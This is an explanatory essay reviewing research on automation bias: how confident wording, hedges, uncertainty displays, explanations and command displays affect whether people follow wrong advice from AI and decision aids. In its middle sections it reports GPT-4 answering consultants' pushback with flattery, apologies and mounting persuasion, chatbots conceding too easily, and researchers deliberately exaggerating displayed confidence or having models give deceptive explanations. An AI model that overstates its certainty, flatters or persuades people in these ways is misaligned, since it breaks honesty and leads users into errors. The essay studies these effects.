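Advisers' confidence also discouraged people from checking the advice. When feedback had a price, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence had no effect on an adviser's influence among people who bought feedback, but among those who didn't, confident advisers had much more influence than unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). People chose whether to buy feedback, though, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

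Users of AI assistants are often in the position of the people who had to pay or got no feedback. A doctor can check an assistant's answer about a drug in a reference work, but this takes time, and if the doctor doesn't check, an error may never be discovered.

### Do people really take too much advice?

A reasonable objection is that people often give advice too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found this in four simple tasks, such as identifying the city in a photograph or spotting sarcasm in an online comment. Participants answered, saw advice presented as an AI's, and could then revise their answer. They knew the advice was right about 80% of the time. Depending on the task, they were right 64% to 73% of the time alone and 74% to 77% after seeing the advice, so they would have done better by always copying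 it.

People changed their response, even slightly, only about half the time. That figure overstates how much they neglected the advice, since someone already sure of an answer has no reason to change it when the advice agrees. But the accuracy figures show that they could have benefited more from the advice.

People seem most likely to underuse advice when they have formed their own view first and the task feels familiar. They give it more weight when the adviser plainly knows more. In the weight-guessing experiment, participants also answered first, but they gave the advice an average weight of about 0.7, probably because the researchers had told them the adviser had seen a full-body photograph. Algorithm aversion instead starts when people see the algorithm make mistakes.

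People can give an assistant's advice too little weight on average and still trust its wrong answers too much. Someone who ignores a third of its good advice and follows half of its bad advice is both underusing it and being misled by it. Experiments need to report what happens when the advice is wrong to show whether wording misleads people.

### Adding "I'm not sure" to a chatbot's answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared AI answers with and without hedges in a study of 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in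 general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| General group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |
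| General group, unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |

The AI that never hedged raised people's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on the questions it got right, but lowered it by 31.7 points, or about half, on the questions it got wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time for people to break even. It was right only half the time, so people were less accurate overall with it (63.9%) than without it (74.2%). They also took longer when using it.

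People without the AI did well because they looked things up. They reported searching the web themselves for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for those with the unhedged AI. This difference fits the classic definition of automation bias.

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy to 72.8%, significantly higher than with the AI that never hedged. General hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase wasn't significant. The separate figures for right and wrong AI answers come from an exploratory analysis, so small differences between them mean little. But when the AI's answer was wrong, even people who saw a first-person hedge did considerably worse than people with no AI.

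The hedges were attached at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. They helped by making people more careful in general. People in the first-person group may even have been warier of wrong answers that had no hedge (they were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people whose AI never hedged). Hedges would probably help more if they appeared mostly on wrong answers.

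However, people who saw the first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to prefer an assistant that sounds sure.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares many more phrases and records how often people relied on an answer that began with each one.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
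| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The middle of this table is the most interesting part. "I would answer it's" makes no claim to certainty, yet people relied on it more often than on "I'm pretty sure it's". A plain answer is therefore not neutral, because people seem to take the absence of doubt as a sign of knowledge. (All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact order may not be reliable.)

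### Showing the model's uncertainty

A newer experiment, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found no such benefit from displaying uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words.

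| Uncertainty display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 52.8% |
| One score for the answer | 76.8% | 43.7% |
| A score for each step | 81.6% | 49.4% |
| Shading on words | 88.1% | 41.7% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed overall accuracy, and if anything people did slightly worse when the AI's answer was wrong. Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty.

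The two experiments gave people different information, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the benefit of "I'm not sure, but". A first-person hedge always expresses doubt, but an uncertainty score can be low even when the answer is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. A low uncertainty score in effect marks a wrong answer as safe, so a display that designers add as a warning can become another confident claim.

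Saying that they didn't trust the AI evidently did little to protect participants from its mistakes. They rated their confidence in their own final answers well above their confidence in the AI's, but in most groups they still agreed with more than half of its wrong answers.

### What people think a model knows

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information users miss. Across their experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each one was to be correct.

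The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to which answers were right than the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher internal probability 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

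Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were most confident when the explanation was long, typically about 60 to 115 words, less confident when it was short, and least confident when the model gave only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". They ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, with no sign of a real difference. Length works somewhat like confident wording, since people apparently take it as a sign that the model knows the subject.

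Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence closely followed the wording. The longer unsure versions often included reasons for doubt, so those differences weren't only about tone. The bare statements isolate tone better, and they showed the same pattern.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. A non-expert who knows that answer A is probably wrong still may not know whether to choose B, C or D. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in only 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases.

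Honest wording is therefore most useful to people who can do something about their doubts, such as searching the web or asking a specialist.

### Arguing with the assistant

A natural way to test a chatbot's answer is to question it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, and in many of them the employees asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions.

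GPT-4's replies became more forceful as the consultants pushed back. At first they added statistics and other information to support the original recommendation. After more questions, they included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, the replies used a wider range of tactics, such as claims to credibility, further arguments and the use of "we".

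In the weight-guessing experiment, feedback protected people because it came from the true weights, not the adviser. A consultant who asks GPT-4 to check its own answer only gets more text from the same source. That text may be longer and more confidently worded than the first reply, and both qualities tend to raise people's confidence in an answer whether or not it is correct.

Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds or how they would have done without GPT-4. The study shows that questioning GPT-4 can lead it to use more persuasion, but not how much damage this does. A forceful defence is appropriate when the original answer is right.

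Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake of giving in too easily. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a familiar reply in which a chatbot concedes the user's point and then makes another error. If a model gives in regardless of who is right, users can learn no more from its agreement than from its resistance.

### A polite chatbot

Tone can matter even when it isn't explicitly about certainty. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a hard 30-question multiple-choice quiz. Some had no help, and the others had a simulated chatbot that gave false answers to nine randomly selected questions. The chatbot wrote either in a neutral, encyclopaedic tone or with polite phrases such as "with respect".

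Students chose the false answer in 25% of trials with the neutral chatbot and 20% with the polite one. These seem to be shares of all 30 questions, since the reported quiz scores would hardly be possible otherwise. If so, students accepted about 83% of the neutral chatbot's false answers and 67% of the polite one's, and politeness would have helped more than Pak and colleagues suggest when they call its effect "modest".

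On the same reading, students got about 13% of questions right when the neutral chatbot was wrong and 23% when the polite one was wrong. Students with no chatbot got 39% of the quiz right. By this rough comparison, both versions made students do worse on the questions the chatbot got wrong, and the neutral one did more harm.

Overall, though, the chatbot helped students a lot. They scored 68% with the neutral version and 69% with the polite one. The chatbot was right 70% of the time, far more often than they were without it, so following it was sensible even though it misled them on some questions. The neutral chatbot's break-even accuracy was only about a third, compared with 75% for the AI medical search engine, mainly because these students knew so little on their own.

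The reason politeness helped is less clear. Students with the polite chatbot found the task more mentally demanding, which suggests they read its answers more carefully. But making its answers polite may also have changed their content. One false answer named an invented architect as the designer of Hearst Castle, and its polite version ended by saying his role "warrants polite further inquiry". That is close to a hedge, so at least some of the benefit may have come from expressed doubt.

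### Measuring how often a model guesses

Most of these experiments used old models. Newer ones are more accurate, but Axios reports that AI tools still give wrong answers in polished, very confident language.

One way to measure the problem is to take the questions that a model did not answer correctly and find the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

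A model's guessing rate is the share of questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. The first gets 70 right and has a guessing rate of 60%, so it gives 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions. The second gets 40 right and has a guessing rate of 30%, so it also gives 18 wrong answers but declines 42 questions. Although the second model has the lower guessing rate, 31% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 20% for the first.

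Estimating how often a model's answers will mislead people therefore requires both its accuracy and its guessing rate. The guessing rate shows how often a model guesses instead of saying that it doesn't know, which is the clearest way to express doubt. It doesn't measure tone, since a model can guess while admitting that it is guessing.

### When overconfident advice helps

The best evidence against honest wording comes from Vodrahalli and colleagues, who found that people underuse advice. They reasoned that if people ignore too much good advice, making it look more certain than it is might help.

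They first trained a model on thousands of responses to predict when people would change their answers and by how much. They then used it to choose how to exaggerate the advice. If A is the original confidence expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the recommended answer is right), the program displayed a confidence of:

1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the advice's actual confidence. A larger α makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and a larger β sets a higher minimum. If β is 1, the display shows at least 73% confidence even for advice no better than a coin toss. The researchers' program chose a large β, so people almost never saw weak advice presented as weak.

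People who saw exaggerated advice generally improved more than those who saw the honest version. Among British participants, the exaggerated advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points more in a task about the periods of paintings and 1.7 points more in the task about cities. The benefit was statistically significant across American and British participants combined.

This is a real benefit, but it depends on advice that is better than the people receiving it. In Tajima's model of reliance, an aid reduces errors by R(A − c), where A now stands for the aid's accuracy, c for the person's own accuracy and R for how often the person follows the aid. If bolder wording raises R by 10 percentage points, the effects would be:

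| Task | Person's accuracy | Advice accuracy | Effect overall | Effect when the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods of paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | +2.6 points | −6.4 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | +0.5 points | −7.3 points |
| Medical questions with the AI search engine | 74.2% | 50.0% | −2.4 points | −7.4 points |

In the last column, the advice is always wrong, so every extra person who follows it loses whatever chance they had of being right. The gain from following correct advice outweighs this loss when the adviser is more accurate than the person, but not when it is less accurate. This explains how exaggerated confidence could help people judge paintings while unhedged answers hurt people looking up medical facts.

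The formula assumes that bolder wording has the same effect on right and wrong advice. The effect may be larger for wrong advice, because Vodrahalli and colleagues' model predicts that people are most likely to change their response when the advice is confidently wrong. Most people start with the right answer, so advice that confidently contradicts them is usually wrong, and it pushes them hardest to change. The researchers don't report final accuracy separately for wrong advice.

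An adviser's average accuracy can also hide the cases where it is weak. A system may be right 90% of the time on ordinary cases but 40% on unusual ones, and a display that exaggerates its confidence everywhere will exaggerate it on the unusual ones too. The experiment gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so they never learned when the adviser was confidently wrong. Over months of use, people would probably notice some of these errors, and the studies of witnesses and weight-guessing suggest that the adviser would then lose more credibility than if it had expressed uncertainty. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't currently suitable for practical use.

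## Why people often miss the machine's error

A wrong cue does little harm if the person notices the error. But in many of the experiments so far, people followed wrong advice even though evidence against it was available. The four main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| People don't look at the other evidence | Records of their clicks or eye movements show that they skipped it |
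| They look, but see what the cue suggests | They open the right displays but don't register what is on them |
| They don't know enough to judge | Similar people also get the case wrong without the aid |
| Checking seems to cost more than it is worth | They check more when it becomes quicker, or when errors cost them more |

The explanations can overlap, since someone may skip the evidence because checking it takes too long.

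### Not looking

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on this question, which measured how many errors people made on simulated flights, some with a computerised aid and some with only their instruments. This appears to be the experiment with 80 students that Skitka describes in the NASA report. The students made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

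Aided students missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, against 3% for the others, and followed about 65% of its wrong directives. Only one student followed none. (The NASA report also puts aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, which doesn't fit its own average number of misses. It may have mixed up the two figures.)

The students without an aid caught nearly all these events using the same gauges and map, so ignorance can't explain the aided students' misses. But we can't tell from their success whether the aided students failed to look at the gauges, or looked and decided to trust the aid.

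To find out, Skitka asked another 70 students to imagine flying a plane with two engines. The computer said that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied in how reliable each source was and how far away the nearest airport was. Their choices averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students averaged −0.01 in a similar story about an overheating car.

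Skitka concludes that people follow wrong directives because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find. This is plausible, but the task in the stories was much easier than flying, because the students had no joystick to control and the experimenter told them exactly how far to trust each source.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and appeared for ten seconds. Fourteen students worked alone, and 42 had an aid that diagnosed the faults. The aid made 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

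Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the same fault correctly, so lack of knowledge again explains little. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other 11 had opened all of them.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that those 11 looked at the readings without taking in what they saw. If they had noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, we would expect them to have hesitated. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, but those who missed it kept to their normal pace. Timing is only indirect evidence, because a person can dismiss a contradiction quickly, so in a second experiment the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked students what they had just seen. They concluded that people can make the error by checking too little,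 by discounting what they find or by not taking it in.

Skitka's evidence suggests that people miss the machine's error because they don't look, but most of the students who missed it in Manzey and colleagues' study had looked. The instructions and workload may explain the difference. Manzey's students had hours of training and an explicit warning to check every diagnosis, while Skitka's had to keep a marker on a moving target throughout.

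Pilots can also see what they expect. In the 1998 study behind the classic definition of automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. They may have filled in these cues afterwards rather than misperceived them at the time. Either way, when records show that a nurse opened a chart, the hospital can't assume that she checked the prediction.

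### When checking seems a waste of time

Not checking can also be a reasonable choice. Suppose a program fills in doses for a pharmacist. Let p be the chance that a dose is wrong, C the cost of letting a wrong dose through, and k the cost of a check. If a check always catches the error, it is worthwhile when:

p × C > k

Suppose a pharmacist takes one minute to check a program's dose, and a wrong dose takes an hour of phone calls and corrections to fix. If the program gets 5% of doses wrong, each check saves three minutes on average (0.05 × 60), so the pharmacist should check. If it gets 1% wrong, each check saves only 36 seconds, less than the check takes, so a pharmacist who wants to save time should stop checking.

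Real checks miss some errors. If the pharmacist's checks catch 90% of them, one error in every 200 doses gets through with the worse program, compared with one in every 100 with the better program, because the pharmacist has stopped checking the better one. The better program still saves time if an error never leads to more than an hour of corrections. Over 100 doses, the worse program requires 100 minutes of checking and 30 minutes of corrections, while the better one requires 60 minutes of corrections.

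Skipping checks becomes a mistake when a few errors are far more serious than the rest. Suppose one wrong dose in 50 is dangerous, and preventing it is worth 1,000 hours of work. Preventing an average wrong dose is then worth about 21 hours. Even with the better program, a one-minute check that caught every error would save more than 12 minutes on average, so the pharmacist should check every dose.

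The program produces only one dangerous dose in every 5,000, so a pharmacist who has handled 1,000 doses has an 82% chance of never having seen one. To a pharmacist who hasn't, each one-minute check appears to save only 36 seconds. Checking therefore seems wasteful, although it is worth more than 12 times the time it takes. Pharmacists also have less reason to spend their own time checking when the patient bears the harm of an error.

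Some evidence suggests that people check less thoroughly when checking takes more work. The students in Manzey's experiment opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis took two readings to verify. When they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. The drop was small, but these students had few other demands on their time and knew the experiment was about faults.

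A system can also make its advice easier to check. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI, but only if they reduce the effort of verifying its advice. A link to the right line of the dosing table might shorten the pharmacist's check from a minute to ten seconds. Checking would then be worthwhile even if no error ever wasted more than an hour.

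### Adopting a chatbot's answer

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, they should check more when someone pays them to be right. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, as part of three experiments on cognitive surrender with 1,372 people. Cognitive surrender is their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out one's own.

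Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult GPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale.

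| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people opened the chat on only about half of the questions, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger than the table suggests. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Some may have reached the same answer on their own, because the AI was recommending the answer that tempts people anyway, and more than half of the answers from people without AI were also wrong. The experiment also didn't record how carefully people read the AI's rationale, so the 79.8% figure doesn't show how often they surrendered their judgement.

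People with access to the AI rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. The AI users' confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong AI answers rose, so whatever scrutiny they gave the answers didn't alert them to the errors.

Using the AI was still a reasonable risk. By the break-even formula, it needed to be right on only about 36% of the questions in the first experiment for people's average accuracy to stay the same.

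In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. This supports Shaw and Nave's conclusion that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender.

Without a bonus or feedback, a wrong AI lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with unaided performance. With them, it lowered accuracy by about 19 points, because unaided performance improved even more than performance with a wrong AI. The unaided figures are rough, since each person answered only one question without AI in this experiment, but they suggest that the incentives mostly made people think harder in general and did not specifically help them resist the AI's errors.

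The second experiment fits less well with the idea that people miss errors because checking takes time and effort. A 30-second limit makes checking harder, so people should have followed wrong answers more often. But people with the limit followed 72.3% of wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people without it. Perhaps few people were checking even without the limit.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the last of their five experiments, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

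| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% |

If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, the share of correct answers wouldn't have fallen. Some must have given up a correct answer they knew or would have guessed.

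When money was at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering paid on average only if the chance of being right was better than even. On these figures, people without AI lost an average of about 0.7 cents per question, and people who saw the AI's answer lost about 6.5 cents. The stakes doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's answers but didn't change it among people without AI. This suggests some people could resist the AI when they had a reason to. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether those people looked anything up or just trusted their memories.

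The experiment doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people, because the researchers picked questions that a fairly weak model would get wrong. They also acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

### Training, accountability and a second person

Skitka tested several remedies, including telling people to check the aid, on 144 students who did the flying task alone or in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

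| What the training said | Average number of wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, in these two ways, and you must check | 2.59 |

Only the training about over-reliance made a significant difference, and students who received it still followed more than two wrong directives on average. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. This makes sense, because an unannounced event comes without a directive to remind people of their training. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no significant difference to either kind of error.

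Working in pairs didn't help either. People often put in less effort when they share responsibility, and the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties. The experiment had only eight crews for each combination of training, prompt and crew size, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results give little support for relying on a second person who is busy with something else.

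People may check a machine's answers more carefully after experiencing its errors than after only hearing about them. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the life-support simulation, in which students who had seen the aid fail during training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which holding people accountable for accuracy did reduce these errors. Among the aided students in Skitka's original experiment, those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility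 followed more of its wrong directives (correlation 0.66). Accountability may therefore work only if people feel that the decision is theirs, which an employer can't achieve just by telling them so.

### Does expertise protect people?

Experts can check faster than novices and are more likely to recognise an error, so they should gain more from checking. A study of programming assistants by Barke and colleagues (2023), cited by Spitzer, Holstein and their co-authors, supports this. Expert programmers could work around an assistant's mistakes and correct them, while novices often struggled.

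In Dratsch's mammogram study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than inexperienced ones, but they still made errors on more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. In the nurse study, experience didn't reliably predict who would recover from the AI's mistakes.

Even highly trained pilots sometimes fail to resist a machine's bad advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on ice forming on an aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and they did worse than pilots without an aid. A later study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

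These findings are easier to reconcile if expertise helps mainly by supplying knowledge. A programmer has to work with the assistant's code and so runs into its mistakes. But nothing forces a pilot to notice that an alert is missing, and an experienced pilot may have learned from years of reliable automation to assume that all is well when no alert appears.

### When explanations mislead

Explanations can reduce the knowledge and effort people need to check an answer by telling them what to look for and where. They help most when the reasons are easier to check than the answer. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while, but someone who is told "89 times 97" can confirm it in a minute. If an explanation is as hard to check as the answer, people are left with another claim to take on trust.

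Spitzer, Holstein and their co-authors tested how incorrect explanations affect people when the advice itself is correct. They had 160 people identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone, and the other three got correct answers from GPT-4o with no explanation, a correct one or an incorrect one, depending on the group. The incorrect explanations mentioned features visible in the picture but attributed them to the wrong style. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

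| Group | Correct with AI support | Correct afterwards, without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The data don't establish the paper's conclusion that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. People who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well afterwards as people who had seen only answers, and better than people who had no AI help. They did worse than people who had seen correct explanations, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085).

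The evidence is better that the incorrect explanations harmed people's understanding. People who saw them described the styles significantly less well than people who saw only answers. While the AI was still helping, they also did significantly worse than the group with correct explanations, which means they rejected more of its correct answers. Someone who learns the wrong features from a machine's explanations of correct answers may be less able to notice its errors, although the experiment didn't test this.

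Explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, with or without an explanation, and people could revise their ratings. GPT-3, a very old model, had written the explanations, and the researchers had selected the best ones.

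Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, wrong labels lowered belief by 1.72 points, and explanations lowered it by another 0.72. People who trusted AI more were more susceptible to the wrong labels, but trust didn't significantly change the extra effect of the explanations. Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking didn't protect people either.

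Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. If most people's first ratings already leaned toward the correct answer, honest explanations had less room to move them, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing than the truth.

Logically invalid explanations, which seemed to support the label but didn't, had a weaker effect. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) therefore suggests that teaching people to reason logically could help protect them. It probably would help against invalid arguments, which a reader can detect without knowing the subject. But a valid argument can start from a false claim, and to catch that, the reader has to know the facts or look them up. Feeling knowledgeable isn't enough, since people who were confident in their own knowledge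 were sometimes more influenced by the misleading explanations.

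## Whether a more assertive system does more harm when it is wrong

A fair test of assertiveness keeps the machine's error the same and changes only how forcefully the machine presents it. Suppose an aid misdiagnoses an engine fault. One group of operators sees the diagnosis as a line of grey text, another gets it with an alarm, and a third can't continue working until they respond to it. A fourth group has no aid. If the third group makes more mistakes than the first, the more forceful presentation did more harm. Comparing the first three groups with the fourth shows whether any of them would have done better without the aid.

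Few studies come close to comparing a forceful system with a gentler one that has the same fault. Many compare a forceful system with no system at all, and the most dramatic evidence comes from accidents. An accident can show that a forceful system did harm, but not how much harm a gentler one would have done.

Researchers have come closest to isolating the effect of assertiveness by varying an AI's wording. Kim and colleagues added hedges to an AI's medical answers at random. People coped better with wrong answers that began with a first-person hedge than did people whose AI never hedged. Confident wording therefore seems to make a wrong answer more harmful. Other kinds of assertiveness are harder to isolate. In the nurse study, for instance, predictions had a stronger effect than highlighted data, but the two also contained different information.

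### Ice on the wings or the tail

The icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested whether wrong instructions do more harm than wrong information. Ice can make either the wings or the tail of an aircraft stall, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over them and they lose lift. The two problems call for roughly opposite responses, so a pilot who treats the wrong one can make things worse. Pilots usually recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but if the tail stalls, they have to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps.

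In the experiment, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches and on the tail in eight, and the other four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid. Another nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the last nine had a command display that recommended a response. The aid was right 70% of the time.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report how often the pilots stalled.

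| Information from the aid | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

By the break-even formula, an aid with these effects has to be right about 83% of the time, and this one was right less often. If the rates applied to every approach, pilots would have stalled on about 39% of approaches with the aid, compared with 30% without it.

These rates combine the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder report that performance fell below the baseline when either display was wrong, and that the drop was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. This is the most direct evidence that a more assertive system does more harm, because both displays came from the same aid with the same overall reliability. But it comes from only nine pilots per display.

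The experiment also covers only one kind of assertiveness, since neither display blocked the pilots' work or took the controls. On the seven-level scale, both displays count as recommendations, because indicating where the ice is already requires an inference. The best experiment on assertiveness therefore compares two systems at the same level.

A command display might do more harm because pilots don't have to work out what to do. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so the pilots had some evidence of their own. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" has to decide how to respond, and may notice in the process that the shaking doesn't fit, while one who reads "pull back" can act without thinking about where the ice is. Similarly, in the flight-planning experiment, pilots given a finished route didn't have to make a decision that would have led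 them to look more closely at the storm.

The result for unfamiliar icing fits this explanation. Sarter's team also surveyed regional airline pilots, and the 386 replies showed gaps and misconceptions in what the pilots knew about icing. A pilot who doesn't know the right response can't use it to check whether a command is wrong.

The researchers drew slightly different lessons from the experiment. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, when pilots must respond immediately and the benefit of a command might outweigh an occasional wrong action. That seems reasonable if the commands are nearly always right, but an emergency also gives the pilot the least time to notice a wrong command and recover from it.

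McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a way to make an icing aid less uniformly assertive. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about the system's confidence. The pilots with the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

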